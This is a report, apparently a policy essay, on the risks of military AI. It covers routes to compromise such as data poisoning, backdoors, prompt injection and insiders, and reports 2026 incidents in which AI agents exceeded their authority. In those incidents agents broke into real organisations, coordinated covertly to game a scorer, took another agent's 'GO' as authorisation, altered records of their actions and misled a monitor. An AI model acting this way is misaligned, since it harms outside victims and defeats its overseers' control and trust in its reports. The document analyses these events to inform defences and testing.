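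Hegseth defended the hurry in a January 2026 speech, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology disputes that the Pentagon has to choose between speed and alignment, and told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". Daniels is right about a classifier that mistakes lorries for launchers, because its errors waste missiles as well as kill civilians. Hegseth's argument is stronger when an adequate system is ready and the existing one is clearly worse, because another year of tests could then lead to more deaths than the new system's remaining faults would.

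The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a formal charter and to deal with the division's staffing, but had done neither by 22 October.

Early deployment could even help auditors if staff checked the results. Suppose they took a random 100 of each day's 24,000 recommendations and checked whether each one was correct, at ten minutes apiece. That would take about 17 hours of work a day, or two or three people. After 100 days they would have checked 10,000 cases from the actual war, including its weather and the enemy's latest deception tactics. They would need a log of the model's inputs and recommendations, and orders to do the checks.

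## How could an enemy, a supplier or an insider compromise them?

Random checks like these would catch ordinary errors, but someone who has secretly gained control of a system has reason to keep its everyday results correct. In two twentieth-century cases, governments relied for years on cipher machines that seemed to work well while outsiders read their messages.

### Enigma

The German navy adopted the Enigma cipher machine in 1926, and the army soon followed. Polish mathematicians broke it in the 1930s and passed their methods to Britain and France as war approached. The historian Ratcliff writes in *Delusions of Intelligence* that by 1945 the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park had broken more than 200 networks of Enigma keys, though many only irregularly or briefly.

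The Allies took care to hide their codebreaking. Commanders could act on a decrypted message only if a second source, such as a prisoner's interrogation, could explain how they knew. The Allies often attributed the information in their reports to an invented spy called Boniface.

Germany had warnings from the start that its Enigma cipher machine was not secure. In 1939, German codebreakers found decrypted copies of their own side's messages in captured Polish files, according to Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a declassified history from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Germans tightened Enigma's procedures but did not believe the Poles could have mounted an attack capable of defeating the machine. Two captured Polish officers later confirmed that their colleagues had read Enigma messages for years before the war. Neither could explain the method, and the Germans concluded that the problem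 was over.

In August 1943 a German agent in the US Navy Department reported that the Allies were reading the orders sent to U-boats. That month, German staff also noticed that Allied forces had turned up at all of the U-boats' recent meeting points at sea. The naval command blamed radar and traitors instead.

Ratcliff attributes the failure to complacency, since investigators repeatedly certified that Enigma was secure. Meyer describes a more worried organisation. By 1944 it had forbidden users to send secret information or operational orders over Enigma and had spread its messages over many more keys, making the codebreakers' work much harder. But these precautions were meant to limit the damage from a stolen or betrayed key, and the Germans never accepted that the machine itself was breakable. They also never lost confidence in a separate cipher teleprinter, though the Allies were reading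 its messages too.

In 1970 a former head of German naval signals intelligence still insisted that the Allies could not have read Enigma regularly, because he thought they would have boasted about it. Britain officially admitted in 1974 that they had read it.

### Crypto AG

From 1970, governments that bought cipher machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG were buying from a firm that foreign intelligence services secretly owned. The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, bought it that year for about $5.75 million, according to *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, the Daily Herald's reprint of a Washington Post investigation based on the two agencies' own histories. The CIA bought out the Germans in 1993 and kept the company until 2018.

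Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, making secure models for friendly governments and rigged ones for the rest. A rigged machine's output looked random but repeated itself often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern, sometimes in seconds instead of months. At times in the 1980s, about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto machines.

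The owners wanted weaknesses that the usual statistical tests would miss and that would look like human error if found. In 1982 Argentina suspected that its cipher machines had helped Britain in the Falklands War. A company adviser flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated speech scrambler. "The bluff worked," according to the CIA's history, and Argentina kept buying from the company.

Crypto AG's owners also improved its products. They brought in Motorola to fix unreliable machines, and customers were eager to buy electronic models that seemed better than the old mechanical ones. A buyer who judged the company by how well its machines ran would have bought more of them. Years of good service are weak evidence that a system is secure, because whoever controls a compromised system may work hard to keep it running so that customers trust it with their secrets.

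Some of the company's own engineers noticed the weaknesses. Juerg Spoerndli and Mengia Caflisch found that they could break one model by comparing just 100 characters of enciphered text with the original. Another engineer, Peter Frutiger, apparently fixed Syria's machines without permission. The company fired him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages. A skilled person who examined the design could therefore find the weaknesses, but the people best placed to do so worked for the supplier.

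A Swiss parliamentary committee concluded that Crypto AG had never sold weak machines to the Swiss government, largely because Swiss officials could inspect and even influence the designs, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020). The committee recommended against buying encryption from foreign suppliers. But domestic suppliers could be dishonest too. Omnisec, another Swiss company, sold insecure equipment to federal agencies, and officials discovered this only in the 2000s.

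### Six ways in

An intruder in an AI system that proposes targets and drafts orders might be able to read, bias, disable or steer it, depending on how they got in, whereas someone who broke an Enigma message could read it but not change it.

| Point of entry | Who could reach it | What they could gain | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone who publishes on the web; contractors who prepare data | Biasing, or disabling on cue; reading or steering if the model controls tools | Records of where data came from; further training on clean data; tests |
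| Model file | The supplier, the cloud host, administrators | Biasing, disabling or steering; a copy to study | Digital signatures; few people with permission to change the file |
| Updates | The supplier, or an intruder in its systems | All four | Tests before installation; a trusted older version to return to |
| Integrator's software | The integrator, makers of add-on applications | All four | Separate permissions; logs; independent code review |
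| Staff with access | Users, administrators, contractors | Reading for an ordinary user; all four for some administrators | Narrow permissions; two people for every change |
| Collected intelligence | The enemy, from outside | Biasing, sometimes steering | Independent sources; records of each report's origin |

Researchers have concentrated on attacks against the model. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages a program on attacks against military AI at the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that an enemy could also target the sensors, the data links and the surroundings that the sensors observe.

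### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means adding material to a model's training data to change its behavior. An attacker may use it to plant a backdoor, a fault that appears only when the input contains a rare trigger that ordinary tests are likely to miss.

Large language models learn mostly from public web pages, which outsiders can edit. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a fixed share of this data, such as 0.1 percent, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national AI institute), trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside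 a model), and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

Models of every size learned to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared if their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data. If an attacker had needed to poison 0.1 percent of the data, as was previously assumed, that would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

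One person can write 250 documents, so the work involved in an attack no longer looks like much protection. However, the planted fault was crude. It made models produce gibberish, which staff would soon notice. A military intruder would probably want something subtler, such as a summary that leaves out one type of launcher. In side experiments, the researchers made models switch from English to German, and used a later stage of training to make models obey harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. They did not test whether more complex faults need more documents. Today's leading models are also thought to have far more than 13 billion parameters.

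The study also did not establish that such a fault would last. Commercial models are first trained on data from the web, then trained further to be helpful and to refuse certain requests. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites earlier evidence that poisoning can survive this further training. Souly and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive, partly because the earlier experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters. In their own tests, more training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching fault.

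Later research examines backdoors in AI agents, which could do more than produce nonsense text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes attacks through the web, which any outsider can attempt, from attacks on later stages of training or on an agent's memory, which require access. It cites work in which an agent with a backdoor used its tools to leak stored user data. Someone who poisons training data could therefore steal information from a system as well as bias its output.

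Filtering the data before training will catch some attacks, but *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoning can survive defences of this kind. Inspection still seems worthwhile, since it exposed the hidden loyalties in Lamerton and Roger's test models. A force can also record where its data came from, which helps it find everything else a suspect source supplied.

A classifier for military vehicles probably learns from pictures that the armed forces collect themselves, so web pages matter less, but somebody has to label the pictures. Souly and colleagues note that developers often hire outside contractors for the data used in later training, and that an adversary could infiltrate them, although researchers have studied this route less. A contractor who labelled one type of launcher as a lorry would teach the classifier to ignore that launcher. If people at two companies label the same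 random sample of pictures, their disagreements may expose him.

### The file, the updates and the software around the model

A finished model is a file that several companies may handle before a soldier uses it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists a version of Claude that the Pentagon could use in a classified cloud from November 2024, through Amazon and Palantir. An intruder at Anthropic, Amazon or Palantir might have had a chance to alter or copy the file. An altered file can bias or steer the system. With a stolen copy, an enemy could test decoys on its own computers until one fooled the model.

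A digital signature lets the customer confirm that the file it received is the one the supplier signed. This detects tampering in transit but does not protect against a dishonest supplier. Crypto AG's rigged machines were genuine Crypto AG products and would have passed any such check.

Any update could compromise the system, because the supplier controls what goes into it. The customer can test each new version before using it, install it at one headquarters before the others and keep the older version ready. A backdoor that waits for a trigger could still get past these precautions. But if headquarters using the new version start getting different results from the others, staff have a reason to investigate.

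An intruder could keep a launcher off the map without touching the model, by altering the integrator's software, which connects the model to the map. The classifier would still detect the launcher correctly, so tests of the model would not reveal the tampering. The integrator's platform is probably the most valuable point of entry, because intelligence, recommendations and orders all pass through it. In the early NGC2 prototype, a single stolen login would have given access to everything. Separate permissions would limit an intruder to one part of the system, and a log stored where the integrator cannot alter it would help investigators find out what the intruder did.

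### People with access

An ordinary user can't change the model but may learn a great deal by questioning it. MeriTalk reports a hypothetical example from Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom. An organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment reports and deployment plans, each suitably protected. Someone then asks which units will have trouble in the next 60 days, and the system produces a list of weak points that none of the original documents contained. A spy once had to find and copy many files to make such a list. Lee's division sells security software, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but his reasoning is sound. Organisations can defend themselves by limiting what the system will combine for each user and by logging the questions people ask as well as the files they open.

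Administrators and engineers can do more damage, so a careful organisation requires two people to approve every change. This works only if the second person is willing to object. The CIA and BND recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, and installed him at Crypto AG as a scientific adviser. He gave the engineers designs he had worked out with American and German codebreakers. His reputation was so high that nobody in the company could challenge him on technical matters, and it also helped reassure suspicious customers.

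### Intelligence that the enemy wants collected

An enemy can mislead a system without breaking into it, because the system collects information about the enemy. Armies have long built dummy guns and sent false radio messages to deceive human analysts. DARPA's *SABER*, the web page for the program Bastian manages, notes that researchers had shown by 2014 that they could manipulate AI if they controlled its input. They have since designed patterns that make a classifier miss an object, though they usually test these in much more controlled conditions than a battlefield.

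Language models have a further weakness because they receive both instructions and information as text. A captured document or an intercepted email may contain a sentence that the model treats as an order from its user. Engineers call this prompt injection. It may make a model that only writes summaries produce a misleading one, or let the enemy steer drones if the model is an agent with permission to move them. The most reliable defence is to give the part of the system that reads enemy material no power to act.

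An enemy can use AI to write many reports at little cost, so the number of reports is also a poor guide to whether they are true. Forty social media posts about a convoy moving north could all come from one enemy office, and a summary might describe them as "multiple sources". An analyst needs to know how many independent origins the reports have, and the system can show her this only if it records where each report came from.

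An enemy can also manipulate the intelligence that an army collects and uses as training data. Suppose an army updates its classifier every year with new pictures of the enemy's launchers, and the enemy parades them in the same distinctive paint each time. The classifier may learn to recognise the paint. If the enemy repaints the launchers before an attack, the classifier could then miss many of them. An investigation of the network would find no intruder, because the enemy never had to break in.

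### Sabotage and slow bias

An intruder with lasting access could wait and disable the system when war breaks out, or bias it gradually in peacetime. Disabling it is far easier to notice. Staff can see within minutes that a screen has gone blank, although they may mistake this for an ordinary crash and restart the system with the intruder still inside. If they suspect an intruder, they will disconnect the system, and he will no longer be able to read it. Britain never tried to jam Enigma's networks into silence, because reading their messages was more valuable.

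Slow bias is harder to see. Suppose a classifier normally misses a share *p* of launchers, and an intruder raises this to *q*. Staff can test it on launchers whose positions they already know. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing the change, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, they need about

[1.645√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.842√(*q*(1 − *q*))]² ÷ (*q* − *p*)²

launchers. If the miss rate rises from 10 to 20 percent, this comes to about 70. For a rise from 10 to 15 percent it is about 250, and for a rise from 10 to 11 percent about 5,700. An army can seldom confirm the positions of that many enemy launchers in peacetime.

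A clever intruder would hide only the launchers that matter most. If one type makes up 5 percent of all launchers and the classifier now misses every one of them, the overall miss rate rises from 10 to 14.5 percent, and staff would need to check results on about 300 known launchers to notice. They would need far fewer if they sorted the results by type. A classifier that usually misses 10 percent of launchers would miss three of the same type in a row only once in 1,000 times if the misses are independent, so three such misses are enough reason to look more closely.

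Intruders can also reveal themselves by using their advantage too often. The Allies came closest to exposing their success against Enigma when they attacked one U-boat meeting after another. An enemy that biases a targeting system to spare its own launchers has to limit how many survive, because too many survivors would raise suspicion.

### The sceptical reply

Many of these attacks may never happen. Classified military networks are separate from the public internet, so an outsider cannot simply log in, and an agent that tries to leak data may have no way to send it out. Someone who poisons web pages cannot see which model learned from them, or whether the fault survived. There appears to be no public case of an enemy compromising an AI model that a military uses for command. DARPA acknowledges on its page that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings.

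Keeping these systems separate from outside networks protects them well against remote control, but less well against material that staff deliberately bring in. The models, their updates and the intelligence they process all come from outside, and the enemy produces some of that intelligence. The trigger for a backdoor in a model could arrive in an intercepted message or in an image of a pattern painted on a roof.

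The lack of a public case is also hard to interpret. Crypto AG's customers had no confirmed case for most of the 48 years in which intelligence services owned the company. But this isn't evidence that anyone has compromised Maven or any other system, and a force that rejected every system it couldn't prove was uncompromised would have none left. DARPA concludes that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". According to DARPA, Bastian said in 2025 that there were no well-developed ways to check deployed systems for such weaknesses.

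His program, SABER, is meant to provide one. It is building a red team to attack these systems as a real opponent might. The plan allows about two years, including nine months of exercises against unmanned ground vehicles and another nine against drones. DARPA awarded BAE Systems $3.9 million for the work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), and Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract that includes field tests. Together the contracts equal about 0.3 percent of the Pentagon's 2027 request for Maven and its companion system.

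No results from SABER appear to be public yet. Its published plan starts with vehicles and drones and does not include command software. That is a sensible start because a red team can see when a vehicle goes off course, whereas a biased target list shows no visible sign of failure. The Pentagon's operational test office, one of the program's partners, has been much reduced.

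## Could a military AI system act outside its orders?

An AI agent can also exceed its authority when no enemy, supplier or insider is steering it. In 2026, agents built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic did this when they broke into organisations unrelated to their tasks. No similar military case appears to be public, so these civilian incidents are the best available evidence of what a military agent might do.

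### When a limit becomes an obstacle

In the earlier example, an agent redirects a drone to fill a gap in its picture of a sector, although it is only allowed to request flights. This could happen if it sent a request and got no answer for an hour. Developers train agents to try another way when the first one fails, so the agent looks for one and finds that the scheduling software accepts changes from its account. It then makes the change itself, treating the rule as an obstacle to get around, like the unanswered request.

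This agent completes its task by a forbidden route, whereas an ordinary fault, such as a coding mistake that sent the drone to the wrong valley, would make the software fail at its task. The agent's behaviour also does not show that it has a lasting aim of its own, such as controlling as many drones as possible. An agent with that aim would carry on after headquarters cancelled the task, while one that was only filling a gap in the picture would have no further reason to touch the drone.

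Engineers can fix a coding mistake. Staff can make overstepping less common by answering requests promptly, or prevent this case by removing the account's permission to change flights. Those two staff measures would not be enough against an agent with a lasting aim, because it would look for another opportunity.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had authorised AI agents to break into particular software on isolated virtual computers without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have worked alone found a way to leave one another messages on an internal server. They also used that server to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. There they gained administrator-level access to parts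 of its systems and obtained some private data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and some 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators did not take payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation.

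The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had found a way to cheat, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained that way. They most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. The version of the scorer that OpenAI was using didn't check for such answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

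One agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the message board, which the first agent took as authorisation, and it went ahead. Other agents called the attack unethical and left. Human soldiers may also obey an order from someone with no authority to give it, but they can usually see who is speaking.

OpenAI had warnings. One of its teams saw messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a server failure in early July didn't know how significant this was. Rebuilding the server incidentally erased the message board, but the agents had made another by 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, but the company didn't connect its agents to the attack until 20 July.

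OpenAI says its current monitors, which read the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and software around its public chatbot can make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. Both results come from the company's own checks after the event. They suggest much of the risk depends on how people set up the agent.

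### More breaches, and a pause that ended

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, but its agents escaped again. In late September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

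In a separate incident that month, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, so OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI barred internet access and had teams of agents try to escape. Some agents reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which the company says it then fixed.

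The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It also reports that METR and Redwood found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

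Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. It later found a fourth case, from January. In all four, Anthropic had authorised Claude to find a piece of secret information in a simulated hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access. A partner's misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the instructions did not state which systems were in scope. One model attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software that 15 real systems installed.

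Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 records of earlier tests. That search missed the January case, which staff found in August while collecting records for METR to examine. A wider search of 481 million records found no other case as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, although most of the agents in those records presumably had no open connection that they could misuse.

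Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes this behavior as biased reasoning and recklessness, but maintains that the models never pursued anything beyond their exercises. Such reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. One that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 case accepted the model's claim that nothing was real.

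### What the UK institute saw and then tested

In July, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations during a hacking exercise run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). This happened in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within an hour.

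Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, or 21 percent of its 43 runs. That shouldn't be read as a steady rate because the runs were not independent: one agent had left messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open connection and the missing filters. AISI agrees that its set-up contributed, and says it had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (deceiving people to gain access). But some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

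AISI then built a simulation to study such behaviour without touching live systems. AISI counted how often a model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of its task, meaning that it put malicious code into software that others would install. With its filters off, GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed local systems were in scope, Astra still did it occasionally.

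Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated. Such requests are therefore useful to a commander only if a person answers them.

OpenAI's own tests rank the models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. Both results can be right because the tests were different. AISI, which has no model to sell, warns that Astra may have behaved differently because it spotted signs of a simulation. Neither figure is a general rate that an armed force could apply to its own missions.

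### ECHOTRIBBLE

The US Army's Cyber Command is developing a tool, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, that would use agents of this kind to attack enemy computers. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes it from documents that the Army circulated to possible contractors. The agents would find their way through an adversary's systems and "neutralize" targets by disabling or deleting them. *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (Help Net Security) quotes the project's page, which says the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". The agents should also copy themselves to other devices, report back as little as possible and delete themselves afterwards. The Army published its notice to companies on 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed its breach.

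The project is at an early stage, and nothing public indicates that a working tool exists. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* says the Army received 65 proposals and heard five finalists between 6 and 8 October. The Army chose one candidate on the last day for a future contract, according to KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE*, which relays a Gizmodo report.

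One reason the Army wants so much autonomy is that an agent inside an enemy network may have no connection to its operators, and every message it sends could reveal it. Operators would set triggers in advance to determine what it attacks and where. Pugh, the Army's cyber adviser, said in October that the Army can't let "potential fears" stop it from using the technology, since adversaries may use it too, MeriTalk reports.

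Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, accepts that an agent may well hit its target but asks what else it will damage in the process. He gives the example of an American water utility that an enemy is using as a base. The Hugging Face case supports his concern, because one agent took over an unrelated customer's application on another company's cloud and set up a base there for later attacks.

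William Marcellino of the research organisation RAND argues that armies can trust a 19-year-old Marine with live ammunition because he knows enough about the world to sense what he shouldn't do. He says current AI lacks this knowledge. Some agents declined to join the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that some models can make such judgements, but hundreds of others facing the same choice took part.

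David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, calls it "incredibly dangerous" to give autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats, because AI systems have knowingly attacked unintended targets. He founded a group that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, but he is right that such attacks have happened. One agent wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and continued.

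Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions about preventing unintended damage. According to the military communications association AFCEA, Cyber Command's head, Lieutenant General Eubank, has said of the command's agents in general that each is trained for a defined job, "so there's no rogue things going on here". But OpenAI's agents also had a defined job, so that alone may not keep an agent within its orders.

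### How far the civilian evidence transfers

Most military agents do work unlike that in the civilian tests, where the laboratories told their agents to hack and turned off safeguards that ship with their products. Anthropic thinks the behaviour seen in those tests is unlikely in ordinary use, which would include drafting orders or sorting reports. An offensive agent is a much closer match, because the Army would also instruct it to hack and couldn't run it with a filter that blocks hacking.

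Even good safeguards might leave a risk when a system is used many times. In AISI's test, 29.2 percent of runs ended in an unauthorised attack. If safeguards cut that rate by a factor of 100, the reduction OpenAI reported for a different test, about three runs in 1,000 would still end in an unauthorised attack. Nobody has tested whether safeguards would reduce AISI's rate by that much.

An agent confined to a closed military network could not repeat the attack on Hugging Face, but it might still take over systems inside the network. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had gained administrative control of a well-defended simulated company network with no internet connection. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs and the older one in all 11 that finished.

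The models were assigned to break in, so that test measured ability rather than disobedience. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a setup error also gave them more access than AISI had intended, and no security staff were there to respond. A military network with alert defenders would be harder to break into. But isolation from the internet did not stop the models from moving around inside the test network, and systems on a command network may carry fire orders.

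Supervision is likely to be worse in a war than in a laboratory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release can't be the main means of control, because the most worrying behaviour appeared later, in monitored use. It recommends introducing agents in stages, monitoring them in real time and renewing their authority regularly. Operators can't monitor an agent in real time while it must stay silent inside an enemy network, and they can't renew or withdraw its authority until it makes contact.

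Suppose an agent has a 0.1 percent chance of overstepping in any hour. The chance that it has done so at least once after *t* hours without contact is

1 − 0.999ᵗ,

which is about 2 percent after a day and 7 percent after three days. If 100 agents went silent for three days, about seven would have overstepped before anyone could check. The real number would probably vary more widely, because copies of one model that meet the same obstacle may all find the same way around it. A whole mission might pass without trouble, and in the next one dozens of agents might stray together.

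A daily check, like the one Eubank described for his command's machine teams, may also come too late. OpenAI's agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and the next day they had administrator-level access to several groups of those servers.

Secrecy also weakens another safeguard, the review of agents' records. Anthropic found its January case while preparing records for outsiders, and METR and Redwood had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning to study. An agent that deletes itself would leave investigators much less to examine unless it had already sent back its log, and the Army's preference for agents that avoid transmitting makes that less likely.

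### Ordinary errors or loss of control

Some people expect military agents to make mostly ordinary errors, such as misjudging which systems belong to the enemy. Anthropic's findings support this view, because each of its agents worked alone on its assigned exercise and none tried to hide what it had done. If so, clearer instructions, solvable tasks and a closed connection might prevent most incidents.

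Others fear a coordinated loss of control, in which many agents pursue an aim together and people can't stop them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". The agents in that attack divided up the work, and some dropped their own tasks to gather access and passwords that might help the group. Nobody has shown a swarm close to what Amodei describes, and agents capable of such a takeover wouldn't necessarily attempt it.

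Evidence on whether AI agents conceal their actions is mixed, even for a single model. Mythos 5 didn't conceal its actions in Anthropic's incident, but in AISI's incident, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless after being challenged. In the Hugging Face case, agents tried to alter records of their cheating, although METR and Redwood found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

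Four observations would help to decide between the two views.

| What people change | Expected if these are ordinary errors | Expected if control is failing | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| They state the limits clearly | Overstepping nearly stops | It continues | Astra still overstepped occasionally |
| They cancel the task | Agents stop | Agents continue or resist | OpenAI and AISI stopped their runs and mention no resistance |
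| They let agents with separate tasks communicate | Agents share tips for their own tasks | Agents adopt a common aim | Both happened in the Hugging Face case |
| They tell an agent that no outsider will see its answers | Answers stay the same | Answers change | Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily |

None of this evidence comes from a military agent. The Army could test its own agents on a closed practice network by giving half of them tasks with no permitted solution, cutting the communications link at random and cancelling some tasks midway. If no agent overstepped its orders in 300 independent runs, the true rate of overstepping in those conditions would probably be below 1 percent. A typical successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in AISI's network test. At that price, computing for 300 runs would cost about $50,000, not counting the practice network or the staff to read the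 logs.

A clean result would still be weaker evidence than a bad one, because the agents might recognise the exercise.

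## Could a failure start a war or lose one?

If an agent oversteps its orders in peacetime, the victim may lose some data. In a crisis between nuclear powers, the same act, or an ordinary fault in a warning system, could persuade a government that a war has begun. At least three times during the Cold War, a machine falsely reported a nuclear attack, and people recognised the mistake before anyone fired.

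### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. So did screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, and some fighter jets took off. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly and found within minutes that none had detected a missile. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computer.

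On 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles and then many more, and bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers changed erratically, the Pentagon's screens showed something different, and NORAD, the source of the data, had detected nothing. Engineers later found a faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's data to the other headquarters. This equipment constantly tested the line by sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip had turned some of the zeros into twos.

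On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later said he had been far from certain. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

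Some invented figures help explain Petrov's reasoning. Suppose the chance of a real attack that night was 1 in 10,000, and the new system raised a false alarm on one night in 1,000. After an alarm, the chance of a real attack would be about 9 percent. Now suppose one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few. The chance of a real attack then falls to about 0.2 percent.

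An AI-run chain might not give officers the same evidence. In 1979 they could look past the screen to the sensors. If one program fused the sensor data and also answered questions about it, a check might only repeat the error. In 1980 the headquarters noticed that their screens showed different numbers. A shared platform such as Maven gives everyone the same picture, so every headquarters would probably have seen the same false number. Software might even have smoothed the erratic counts into a believable estimate.

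A language model could easily reproduce Petrov's argument about five missiles, since many people have written about him. Petrov also distrusted the equipment, which was new. That distrust would be harder to preserve, because an officer who has seen a system give correct warnings for ten years is more prone to automation bias.

Software could also have caught two of these errors faster than people did. A standard error check on the messages should have exposed the faulty chip, and a program that compared each warning with the raw sensor data would have found the 1979 mismatch in seconds. That favours using AI as a second opinion, with its own separate feed from the sensors. Three successes are also weak evidence about human judgement. Even if the three cases were a fair sample, people could still fail to catch more than half of such errors.

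### Language models in simulated crises

The larger worry about language models is the advice they might give. Researchers have tested this in wargames, mostly without people.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early study in which a single model played all eight fictional nations in each run, for 14 simulated days. Each nation chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

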